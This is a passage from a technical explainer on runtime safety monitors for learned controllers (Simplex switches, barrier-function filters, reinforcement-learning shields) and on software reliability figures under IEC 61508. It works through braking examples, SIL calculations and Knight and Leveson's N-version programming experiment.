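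The safe set depends on the backup. A car that can only brake has a smaller safe set than one that can also swerve. An aeroplane's backup has to end in a state it can maintain in the air, such as circling clear of obstacles. For a spacecraft, this could be a safe orbit.

For simple machines, engineers can write down a formula for the safe set. For more complicated ones, the monitor can simulate the backup at run time and check that it meets every requirement on the way to a state already known to be safe. Simulation is easier but less exact. A simulation that checks an aircraft's position once a second can miss a narrow ridge between two points, and a longer forecast is more sensitive to errors in the model.

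### A braking example

Suppose a learned model drives a car, and a backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². Phan and colleagues give the braking distance for this kind of backup as v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 20 m/s, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop.

If braking starts 0.2 seconds after the measurement, the car travels another 4 m first, and the monitor must allow for that distance. If the sensor may overstate the distance by up to 3 m, the monitor must add another 3 m. The switch must therefore act when the sensor reads 47 m. In the worst case, the obstacle is then 44 m away, and the car has 40 m left when the brakes engage, which is just enough to stop.

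The 4 m figure holds only if the car's speed stays constant during the delay. If the primary controller is accelerating at 3 m/s², the car reaches 20.6 m/s before braking starts, and the switch has to act at about 49.5 m. The monitor therefore has to check the proposed command as well as the current state.

Now suppose the distance comes from a learned detector, which fails to recognise an overturned lorry. With no obstacle reported within 47 m, the monitor lets the car continue. The calculation is still deterministic, but the car hits the lorry at 20 m/s. The guarantee depended on the sensor overstating the distance by no more than 3 m, and this error was far larger.

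### Filters that change commands as little as possible

A Simplex switch either accepts a command or replaces it completely. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the proposed one. The filter uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. It then minimises

‖u − u_des‖², subject to ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

where u_des is the proposed command, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The condition lets the machine approach the edge of the safe set, but only more and more slowly.

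For the car, h can be 10d − v², where d is the distance to the obstacle. If α(h) = h, the condition becomes

u ≤ −5 + h/(2v)

where u is the car's acceleration. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and the primary controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². Ignoring delay and sensor error, the filter allows this at 80 m. At 60 m it allows no acceleration, at 50 m it brakes at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m it brakes at the full 5 m/s². A steeper α makes the filter act later and more sharply. With α(h) = 4h, it would still let the car coast at 45 m.

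Researchers disagree about how smooth such filters are. Hobbs and colleagues recommend them partly because their output varies smoothly, whereas a Simplex switch can jump back and forth. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) warns that small fluctuations near the edge can turn a filter's constraints on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the actuators. Both could be right, since a filter that is smooth in a mathematical model may still respond to noise in real measurements.

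A filter can also fail to find a solution. If a car has to brake for an obstacle but must not slow down too quickly for the vehicle behind, no command may satisfy both constraints. For some machines, the optimisation may also not finish in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution.

### Shields for learning by trial and error

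In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. On a real machine, some of those actions could cause damage. A shield prevents this by replacing any action that would take the machine out of the safe set. The proof is the same as before, because it doesn't depend on whether the controller is still learning.

But a controller trained behind a shield may not learn to act safely without it. Phan and colleagues compared two training methods on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright. Whenever the controller proposed an action from which the backup might not recover, the first method substituted the backup's action and used it as the training example. The second method penalized the controller for the proposal, and the backup then ended the attempt safely.

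The researchers trained controllers with two learning algorithms for a million steps each and tested them from 1,000 random starting positions. With both algorithms, the controllers trained on the backup's actions made an unrecoverable proposal in every test, while those that had received penalties made none. This is probably because training on the backup's actions never showed the controller what was wrong with its own proposals.

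The result comes from one simple simulated system, and a controller with no failures in 1,000 tests could still fail about once in 300 or 400 runs. But it is a reason to keep the shield after training. It also shows that a shield can hide how unsafe a controller is unless someone counts the shield's interventions.

### Checking the backup's plan at run time

A conventional Simplex system needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance, which is difficult if the best backup is a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each of the backup's plans before the machine relies on it.

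At each step, the primary controller proposes one command, and the backup extends it into a sequence that ends in a safe state. For a car, the sequence might be to accelerate for a tenth of a second, then brake to a standstill and stay there. The checker simulates the sequence and accepts it if the machine would stay safe throughout and would remain safe forever if it then kept repeating the last command. After accepting a sequence, the checker carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the checker carries out the next command from the last sequence it accepted.

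The safety proof is again by induction. The system must start with a safe sequence in storage. A correct checker replaces it only with another safe sequence, so the machine always has one to follow, whatever either controller proposes. A second theorem shows that the primary controller keeps full control if it always leaves a way to recover, the backup always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the checker accepts every safe sequence. This theorem is needed because the safety proof also holds for a checker that rejects everything, like the gate that blocks every payment.

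Mehmood and colleagues demonstrate the method in a simulation of 15 aircraft flying across a circle. When neural networks control the aircraft directly, two of the aircraft collide. With the checker, all 15 cross while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembles a roundabout.

The method requires proofs about the checker and its model of the machine instead of the backup. Engineers no longer need to know that the neural network always finds a safe action, but the simulation still has to be accurate and fast.

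For a moving machine, "fail-closed" roughly means following a stored plan after a timeout, but that isn't always the right response to a fault. For example, Auto GCAS, a system that prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, must not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### When two backups conflict

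Backups are harder to combine than Schneider's monitors, because each one does something, and an action that avoids one danger can create another.

Suppose the car in the example has a lorry 10 m behind it, also travelling at 20 m/s, and the lorry can brake at only 3 m/s². The car needs 40 m to stop and the lorry about 67 m. Full braking keeps the car from hitting the obstacle but causes the lorry to hit the car. The car may be in both the safe set for the obstacle and the safe set for the lorry, but neither set's backup keeps it in both.

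Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle such conflicts in aircraft, where an ASTM standard already discusses designs with several backups. In a modular design, separate backups avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, and the switch responds to the most urgent danger first. Engineers can verify each part separately, but an aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground may enter forbidden airspace. An integrated design handles all the dangers together and can find a better manoeuvre, but it takes longer to develop and costs much more.

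### The price of caution

Engineers can always make a safe set smaller, because a backup that takes over too early still prevents collisions. But it then interrupts the primary controller unnecessarily. If the car's designers assumed that roads were icy all year and that the car could only decelerate at 1 m/s², the backup would take over 200 m before every obstacle.

Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. The backup can recover from larger errors on some bends than on others, so a single safe region for all bends can include only the states from which it can recover on every bend. Jäger and colleagues instead compute a separate region in advance for each range of curvature. While the robot is driving, the monitor combines only the regions for the curvatures expected during a recovery. The combined region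 is at least as large as the one for all bends, because the backup has to be able to recover only on those curvatures.

The robot also had two backups. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. In the tests, the primary controller was made to steer in the wrong direction for three seconds. In 1,000 simulated runs with both backups, the robot was on average 0.44 m off its path when a backup took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when it had only one or the other. Having both backups therefore gave the primary controller 3 to 5 cm more room. No test used a single region for all bends, so the results don't show how much the separate regions help.

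In these simulations, the robot behaved exactly as the model predicted and never exceeded its 1 m limit, although the monitor checked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead. Jäger and colleagues then used a more realistic simulation, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and finally a real robot. The table gives the largest distance from the path on circular tracks.

| How far ahead the monitor looks | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
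|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The proof applied to the simplified model, and the real robot broke the limit by more than 10 m. Looking further ahead solved the problem in these tests, but nobody has proved that 0.75 seconds is always enough. The longer lookahead also made the monitor more cautious. The real robot then stayed at least 32 cm inside its limit, several times the room gained from the second backup.

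At 0.5 seconds, each backup kept the real robot within 1 m when used alone. The violations occurred only when the system could switch between them.

A neural network trained on a human driver's commands drove the robot along a city route, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path and the backup took over about once per run. These runs show that the system can work, but three are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

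### What the proofs assume

All these proofs depend on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. Those assumptions mostly still hold when the controller is learned, but a learned sensor can violate some of them.

| Assumption | In the braking example | With a learned controller | With a learned sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor knows the true state within a bound | The sensor overstates distance by at most 3 m | Holds if the monitor has its own measurements | Fails unless someone establishes a bound |
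| The model of the machine and its surroundings is valid | The car can brake at 5 m/s² and the obstacle stands still | Holds if the model covers every state the controller can reach | Holds unless the sensor also estimates road grip or predicts movement |
| The layer acts in time | Braking starts within 0.2 s | Holds if the controller can't slow the monitor down | Holds only if recognition also fits into the 0.2 s |
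| The actuators work | The brakes respond | Holds | Holds |
| The constraint is correct | "Obstacle" covers everything the car must not hit | Holds | Fails for anything the sensor doesn't recognise |

The model can be wrong even if no part of the system is learned. If a wet road reduces the car's deceleration to 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop instead of 40. In the worst case, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

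The model also has to include what other people might do. Suppose a child steps out 15 m in front of the car. The car was in the safe set a moment earlier but no longer is, and it will hit the child at about 17 m/s even if the backup reacts perfectly. To keep the guarantee, the designers would have to assume that someone may step out from behind any parked vehicle. The car could then pass parked vehicles at no more than about 11 m/s. If they assumed that someone might appear right in front of the bumper, the car could never move.

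If the controllers share a computer with the monitor, a neural network that uses too much processing time could delay the check. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on separate hardware. In tests on the real robot, Jäger and colleagues measured an average of 0.03 milliseconds per decision and a maximum of 4.13, well under the 50 milliseconds available. But this maximum comes from about 82,000 decisions and isn't a proven upper limit, and they call for a formal timing analysis.

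Someone also has to program the switching condition correctly. In one worked example, Hobbs and colleagues print it backwards, so the backup controls the machine well inside the safe set and releases it near the edge. The surrounding text makes the intended condition clear, but a programmer who copied the formula would get a deterministic switch that does the opposite of what it should.

### Replies to the problem of learned sensors

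Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers have access to the full state of the machine. They note that one can usually reconstruct missing parts from earlier states and actions, but that doing so is prone to error. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) considers systems in which learned models turn camera images into a description of objects and their positions. Errors in perception carry over into this description and limit how reliable a monitor that uses it can be.

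One reply is to prove a limit on the sensor's error. If the sensor never overstates distance by more than ε metres, the monitor can subtract ε from every reading and the original proof holds again. The car must then brake earlier. With an ε of 20 m, the car in the example would have to brake at 64 m instead of 47 m. A larger problem is that no finite ε covers an obstacle that the detector misses completely. To rule that out, engineers would need to prove that the detector recognises every object the car must not hit, in every kind of weather and light.

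A weaker reply is to estimate the limit from data. Zheng and colleagues point to conformal methods, which Ray also uses for judges of text. Suppose engineers collect 999 cases in which they know the true distance, and set ε to the largest overstatement among them. If new cases resemble the old ones, the chance that the next overstatement exceeds ε is at most 1 in 1,000. But if the detector missed the object in five of the 999 cases, those overstatements count as infinite. The lowest failure probability the method can then guarantee with a finite ε is 6 in 1,000.

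This method needs a lot of data. Setting a limit that fails only once in a million cases would take about a million examples. The failure rate is also an average over all conditions. If 1% of the examples come from fog and the limit fails in 5% of those, fog adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but a car in fog faces the full 5%. Engineers can set separate limits for different conditions, but each limit needs its own data. Errors also tend to persist. A detector that misses an overturned lorry in one image will probably miss it in the next, so checking ten images a second doesn't provide ten independent chances to brake.

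Zheng and colleagues also want perception systems to report when their outputs are uncertain or when conditions are outside those they were designed for, so that the monitor can slow the machine down or switch to the backup. This helps with a dirty lens or heavy rain but causes more unnecessary stops. It doesn't help when the detector wrongly reports, with high confidence, that the road is empty.

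Another option is to measure distance with a second sensor that doesn't use the learned model, such as a radar that triggers the brakes whenever it receives a strong echo. As with two judges in one gate, the benefit depends on how much the errors of the camera and the radar overlap. The radar adds little if the obstacles the camera misses also reflect radar poorly. It will also trigger the brakes for some harmless objects, such as metal signs. Braking for no reason on a motorway can cause a crash, whereas a lift door that reopens for no reason only delays people by a few seconds.

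The designers can restore the proof by relying on the radar alone and applying default deny to the road, so that the monitor treats every stretch as blocked unless the radar confirms that it is clear. This requires a proven limit on the radar's errors, which may be easier to obtain than one for a neural network. It also lowers the car's top speed. If the radar can confirm only the next 30 m, with the same 3 m error and 0.2-second delay, the car can't drive faster than about 15 m/s, however far ahead its camera can see.

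## Reliability figures and what standards require

The braking proof in the previous section assumed that the brakes would respond. But brakes, valves and relays sometimes fail, so engineers in the process industries estimate how likely a safety layer is to be out of order when it is needed. Standards set limits on that estimate.

### Putting a number on a relief valve

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety systems built from electrical and programmable parts. It assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to each safety function, such as opening a relief valve when a reactor vessel gets too hot. If a function acts only on demand, the level limits its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when needed. SIL 1 requires a PFD below 1 in 10. Each higher level divides the limit by ten, so SIL 4 requires a PFD below 1 in 10,000.

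The failures that matter most are the ones nobody notices. A relief valve that has seized shut looks like a working one until someone tests it or the vessel overheats. Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate λ, and technicians test the equipment at intervals of T. For one channel, meaning one complete chain of sensor, electronics and valve, engineers use the approximation

PFD ≈ λT/2

The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT, and a failure at a random moment leaves the channel dead for half the interval on average. With one undetected dangerous failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044, which is within the limit for SIL 2. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.00037, within the limit for SIL 3. (IEC 61508 attaches other conditions to each level, so the number alone does not earn it.)

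The formula assumes that every test finds every failure. Suppose the yearly test opens the valve but doesn't check the sensor over its full range, and so misses 10% of the failures. If nobody replaces the equipment for ten years, the missed failures accumulate, and the average PFD nearly doubles to 0.0083.

Suppose the plant adds a second channel with its own valve, and either valve is enough to protect the vessel. If the channels fail independently, the PFD is about (λT)²/3, or 0.000026. This is slightly worse than the square of 0.0044, because both channels are most likely to be in a failed state at the same time of year, just before the test.

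Channels are rarely that independent. Two valves from the same batch may corrode at the same speed, and the same technician may adjust both of them wrongly. Engineers often represent this with a fraction β of failures that disable both channels at once:

PFD ≈ βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3

If β is 10%, the pair's PFD is about 0.00046, nearly 18 times the figure for independent channels, which moves the pair from the SIL 4 range to SIL 3. Shared failures account for about 95% of the total, so a third channel of the same kind would lower the PFD only to 0.00044. The second channel is still worth having because it reduces the PFD almost tenfold, but testing a single channel every month would reduce it slightly more.

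### Missed trips and spurious trips

In the arrangement above, either channel can trip the plant, meaning shut it down or relieve the pressure. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting. It reduces missed trips but adds a second source of spurious trips, the industrial equivalent of false blocks.

Suppose each channel trips without cause an average of once every ten years, technicians repair it within a day, and 10% of both kinds of failure are shared. The common arrangements then compare as follows.

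| Channels that must agree to trip | Chance of a missed trip | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 0.0044 | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.00046 | One in 5 years |
| Two out of two | 0.0083 | One in 100 years |
| Two out of three | 0.00050 | One in 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting misses almost as few trips as one-out-of-two and has far fewer spurious ones, but it needs a third channel. If the channels were independent, a spurious trip would occur only about once in 6,000 years, but here too shared failures limit the improvement.

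The gate with two fallible judges, described earlier, used one-out-of-two voting, which means it blocked any payment that either judge rejected. If it blocked only payments that both judges rejected, it would have fewer false blocks and more misses.

### What a channel does when it loses power

A channel can also fail in a way that everyone notices, such as when it loses power, and the designer has to decide what happens then. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* added an appendix of design requirements to the US licensing rules for reactors. Criterion 23 covers the protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and starts the response to them. If this system is disconnected, loses power or is exposed to conditions such as fire or steam, it must fail into a safe state or another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable on some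 other defined basis.

The second option matters because some protective actions do damage when they aren't needed. A reactor can usually drop its control rods on a loss of power without harm, but spraying water inside the reactor building can ruin equipment. A designer might make the spray depend on power to start, and justify this by showing that a separate supply will be available. Such a system could meet the criterion, although "fail-closed" would be a poor description of it.

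The examples in Criterion 23 are physical conditions. A fully powered channel with a coding error may not enter a failed state, and can keep computing the wrong answer while passing all its self-checks.

### Why the formulas leave out software faults

The failure rate λ describes parts that break or wear out, which code doesn't do. Software faults are systematic, so two channels that run the same program share all of them. For those faults, β is 100% and the second channel gives no protection. Yearly tests find them only if the technicians happen to try the conditions that trigger them.

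Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the usual reliability calculations for redundant hardware leave out design faults. They add that replacing the software with hardware usually doesn't help, because a circuit that does an equally complicated job may be just as hard to check. A bimetallic thermostat is easier to trust than a programmable one mainly because it does less.

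Engineers also can't infer as much about untested conditions from a software test as from a test of a physical part. A beam that holds ten tonnes will almost certainly hold nine, but a program that works at 90 and 100 degrees may still fail at 95, because software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much stress.

IEC 61508 deals with this by recommending development methods, which become more demanding at higher levels. Software inherits the numerical reliability requirement of the safety function it carries out, but the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find this odd. They know of very few cases in which developers have demonstrated to an assessor's satisfaction that the software meets the requirement.

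It is therefore unclear what a SIL implies about a program. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreed view of what following its recommended practices proves. They also complain that nobody collects the evidence that could settle the matter, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. This lack of evidence also affects the proofs in the previous two sections.

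### Whether software can have a failure probability

Some engineers object to assigning software a failure probability at all. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli summarized the objection as the claim that software "is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". On this view, a faulty deterministic gate always fails on some inputs and never on the others, so it doesn't have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing.

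Butler and Finelli explain that a program containing no randomness still fails at random because its inputs arrive unpredictably from the world. Ladkin and Littlewood represent the program's behaviour as a fixed function that equals 1 for each input the program handles correctly and 0 for each input it doesn't. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the probability that this function equals 0 for an input drawn from those the program will receive in use.

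A program's failure probability depends on where it is used. Suppose a trip program mishandles temperature readings below −20 °C. Such a reading might occur in one demand out of 50 at a plant in northern Norway, but would never occur at a plant in Singapore. The program's PFD from this fault is then 0.02 in Norway and zero in Singapore. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993 about operating systems, whose reliability varies greatly from site to site.

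This reply works only if nobody is choosing the inputs. Someone who learns which payment the transfer gate mishandles can submit that payment every time, so the gate's failure probability against that person is 1. Ladkin and Littlewood mention an insider who knows how to switch critical software into maintenance mode and could keep it out of action almost continuously.

The dispute hadn't ended by 2011. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect still regarded probabilities for design faults as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. Others accepted that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours, and used this to defend the aviation guidance of the time, DO-178B, which based certification on the software's development process. Littlewood and Strigini reply that calling one process better than another is itself a claim about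 how often the resulting systems will fail. If the evidence justifies only modest confidence in a flight control system, they would prefer a method that reveals this rather than hiding it.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. A developer who only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

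### How much testing a figure needs

Suppose a program fails on each demand with probability p, independently of earlier demands. The chance that it survives n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p, engineers need a run of successes so long that a program with failure probability p would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

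The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For a PFD of 1 in 10,000, the program has to handle about 30,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same reasoning applies to continuous operation, with hours in place of demands. Ladkin and Littlewood give these figures for the limits in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508:

| Level | PFD below | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Failures per hour below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
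|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

If the program fails once and nobody changes it, the number of demands needed to show a failure rate no worse than 1 in 10,000 rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. If someone repairs it, a cautious engineer starts counting again from zero, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

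Civil aviation has a stricter target, usually one catastrophic failure per billion hours for the most critical equipment. By the same formula, demonstrating this requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that even at this failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

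Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to verify a slightly different requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in about 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy until the first failure would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. One failure is also far too few for a reliable estimate.

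Fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation requirement. Finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the program's average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the average. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

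Reliability is easier to demonstrate by testing when a layer acts rarely and engineers can test it quickly. If a plant needs its relief function once a year, 30,000 real demands would take 30,000 years. But if a computer can simulate a demand in one second, 30,000 of them take a little over eight hours. The protection system of one proposed British reactor had a required PFD of one in a billion, according to Littlewood and Strigini in 2011. At one second each, the 3 billion simulated demands needed to support that figure would take 95 years on one computer, or about five weeks on 1,000.

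The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. If the marking program is based on the same misunderstanding as the program under test, the engineers will record 3 billion successes and learn very little.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can't establish a low enough failure rate for avionics, but questions whether the software itself has to achieve that rate. As Ladkin and Littlewood describe his argument, the expected number of accidents has an upper limit because other safeguards stop some software failures from causing accidents, and engineers correct faults that appear in service. The argument depends on someone noticing each failure and grounding or repairing the other aircraft before it recurs.

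### What the test figures assume

Developers sometimes want to use past service instead of tests. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has records of about 100 million failure-free hours, well above the 30 million the table requires. They reject the claim because what the operating system does can depend on everything that has happened since it started. One "input" is therefore the entire sequence of events between start-up and shutdown, including the timing. Hardly any such sequence will ever occur twice, so the client's records cover a tiny part of what could happen.

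The mathematics therefore applies only to a program that is deterministic and starts each demand from the same state. Many reactor protection systems qualify because they reset after every use. A program that keeps some memory can also qualify if it resets at known times, in which case everything between two resets counts as one input.

The transfer gate from the first section clears its totals at midnight, so a whole day of payments counts as one demand. At that rate, 30,000 failure-free demands would take 82 years. If the gate treats each recipient separately, the company could count each recipient's day as its own demand. With 100 suppliers, it would reach 30,000 in 300 days, but that count would still not cover a fault that appears only when two suppliers' payments arrive together.

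The future inputs must also follow exactly the same distribution as the past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode after a certain combination of inputs and then stops doing its critical job. The old users never produced that combination. If a new user occasionally does, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two sets of inputs differ only in this respect.

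Another danger is a dependence that nobody knows about. In one assessment, the developers assured the assessors that their software didn't use GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of trouble-free service with GPS available would not have revealed this dependence.

Finally, the records must include every failure. The company's log may record 30,000 decisions by the transfer gate as correct, but if nobody checked whether the payments were within the cap, the log would miss any failure that nobody complained about.

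### Knight and Leveson's experiment

If one program can't be shown to be reliable enough, developers might combine several. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Butler and Finelli show how much this could achieve if the programs failed independently. With three versions that each fail with probability p, the chance that at least two fail together is

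3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a million, this is 3 in a trillion. At one decision per second, the voted system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests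 wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

This produced 27 programs. Knight and Leveson ran each of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007.

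At least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 126. In two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the shared mistakes show how this can happen without copying. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. The coincident failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people make mistakes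 in the same places.

The experiment drew strong criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and classroom programmers, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They expected a rigorous process to remove most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

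In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their critics had never tested for independence in their own experiments. The failure rates those experiments did report were much higher. Knight and Leveson also dispute the remark about diversity, because their short specification let programmers choose the method, whereas a longer one from Los Angeles prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either, as one participant with more than ten years of professional programming had faults that caused failures in the same cases as those of a student with none.

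A separate experiment led by NASA provides the best support for the result. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and the failures again weren't independent. Both experiments used students and fairly small programs, so they don't show how strongly failures would coincide in a large commercial system. But anyone who multiplies failure rates has to show that the failures are independent, and these experiments make that hard to assume.

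Voting still reduced failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. In NASA's experiment, voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. A developer could therefore reasonably use several versions, but would be wrong to calculate their combined reliability by multiplying their individual failure rates.

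More experiments of this kind can't justify multiplying the versions' failure rates for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no coincident failures, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate several hundred times lower than the true one.

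Engineers can instead look for shared weaknesses directly. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) gives the US nuclear regulator a method for finding designs in which one common fault could disable several parts of a computer-based protection system.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, notes that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models have made programs so cheap to produce. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason for caution, since 27 programs from one model could reflect the same misconceptions at least as easily as the 27 written by students did.

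### One complicated channel and one simple one

In one case, engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. In this case, either of two channels can shut down the plant. One is complex and certainly has faults, while the other is so simple that it may have none. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how this design gives the assessor a simple formula.

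The system can fail only if the complicated channel fails on a demand and the simple channel contains a fault. Whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so the probabilities multiply:

PFD ≤ (PFD of the complicated channel) × (chance that the simple channel has any fault)

If the complicated channel has a PFD of 1 in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system's PFD is at most 1 in 100,000. The formula pessimistically assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complicated one does.

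About 3,000 failure-free tests could support the first number. The second needs a different kind of evidence, such as a proof or a careful review. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence that a program may be perfect, but provides little evidence of how often an imperfect one would fail. Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyse completely can improve the second number. But the assessor has to choose the 1 in 100 by judgement, and "perfect" means only that the program matches its specification. The formula won't reveal a wrong temperature limit that both channels share.

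### How the standards treat learned components

A learned component with frozen weights can be deterministic, so the mathematics of testing can apply to it as well as it does to ordinary code. If an obstacle detector handled 30,000 representative scenes without a mistake, this would support a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for scenes of the same kind. Retraining would create a new program, and the count of test scenes would restart from zero.

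The larger difficulty with IEC 61508 is that it relies on development methods. Reviewers can compare a line of code with the requirement it implements, but they can't do this with one of a neural network's millions of weights. The 2010 edition offers no method for training a component to a given SIL. Its only direct comment on artificial intelligence is a recommendation against using it to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 and above.

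The SIL a component must meet therefore depends on where it sits. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the software that carries out a safety function takes on that function's SIL, and so does any other software that developers can't clearly separate from it. A learned detector that signals to the brakes whether the road is clear is part of the safety function, while a language model that sends proposed payments to a separate gate can stay outside it.

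ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, makes a similar distinction based on how a system uses the AI. It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. They aren't enough by themselves for the second, but engineers can identify the properties they need and find ways to achieve them. For the third, nobody knows how to do this. TR 5469 gives guidance and sets no requirements that a manufacturer could comply with. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply those requirements.

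ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles and supplements the existing car standards. Developers who follow it build a safety argument that covers the training and test data as well as the finished model. The document is a publicly available specification, which requires less international agreement than a full ISO standard.

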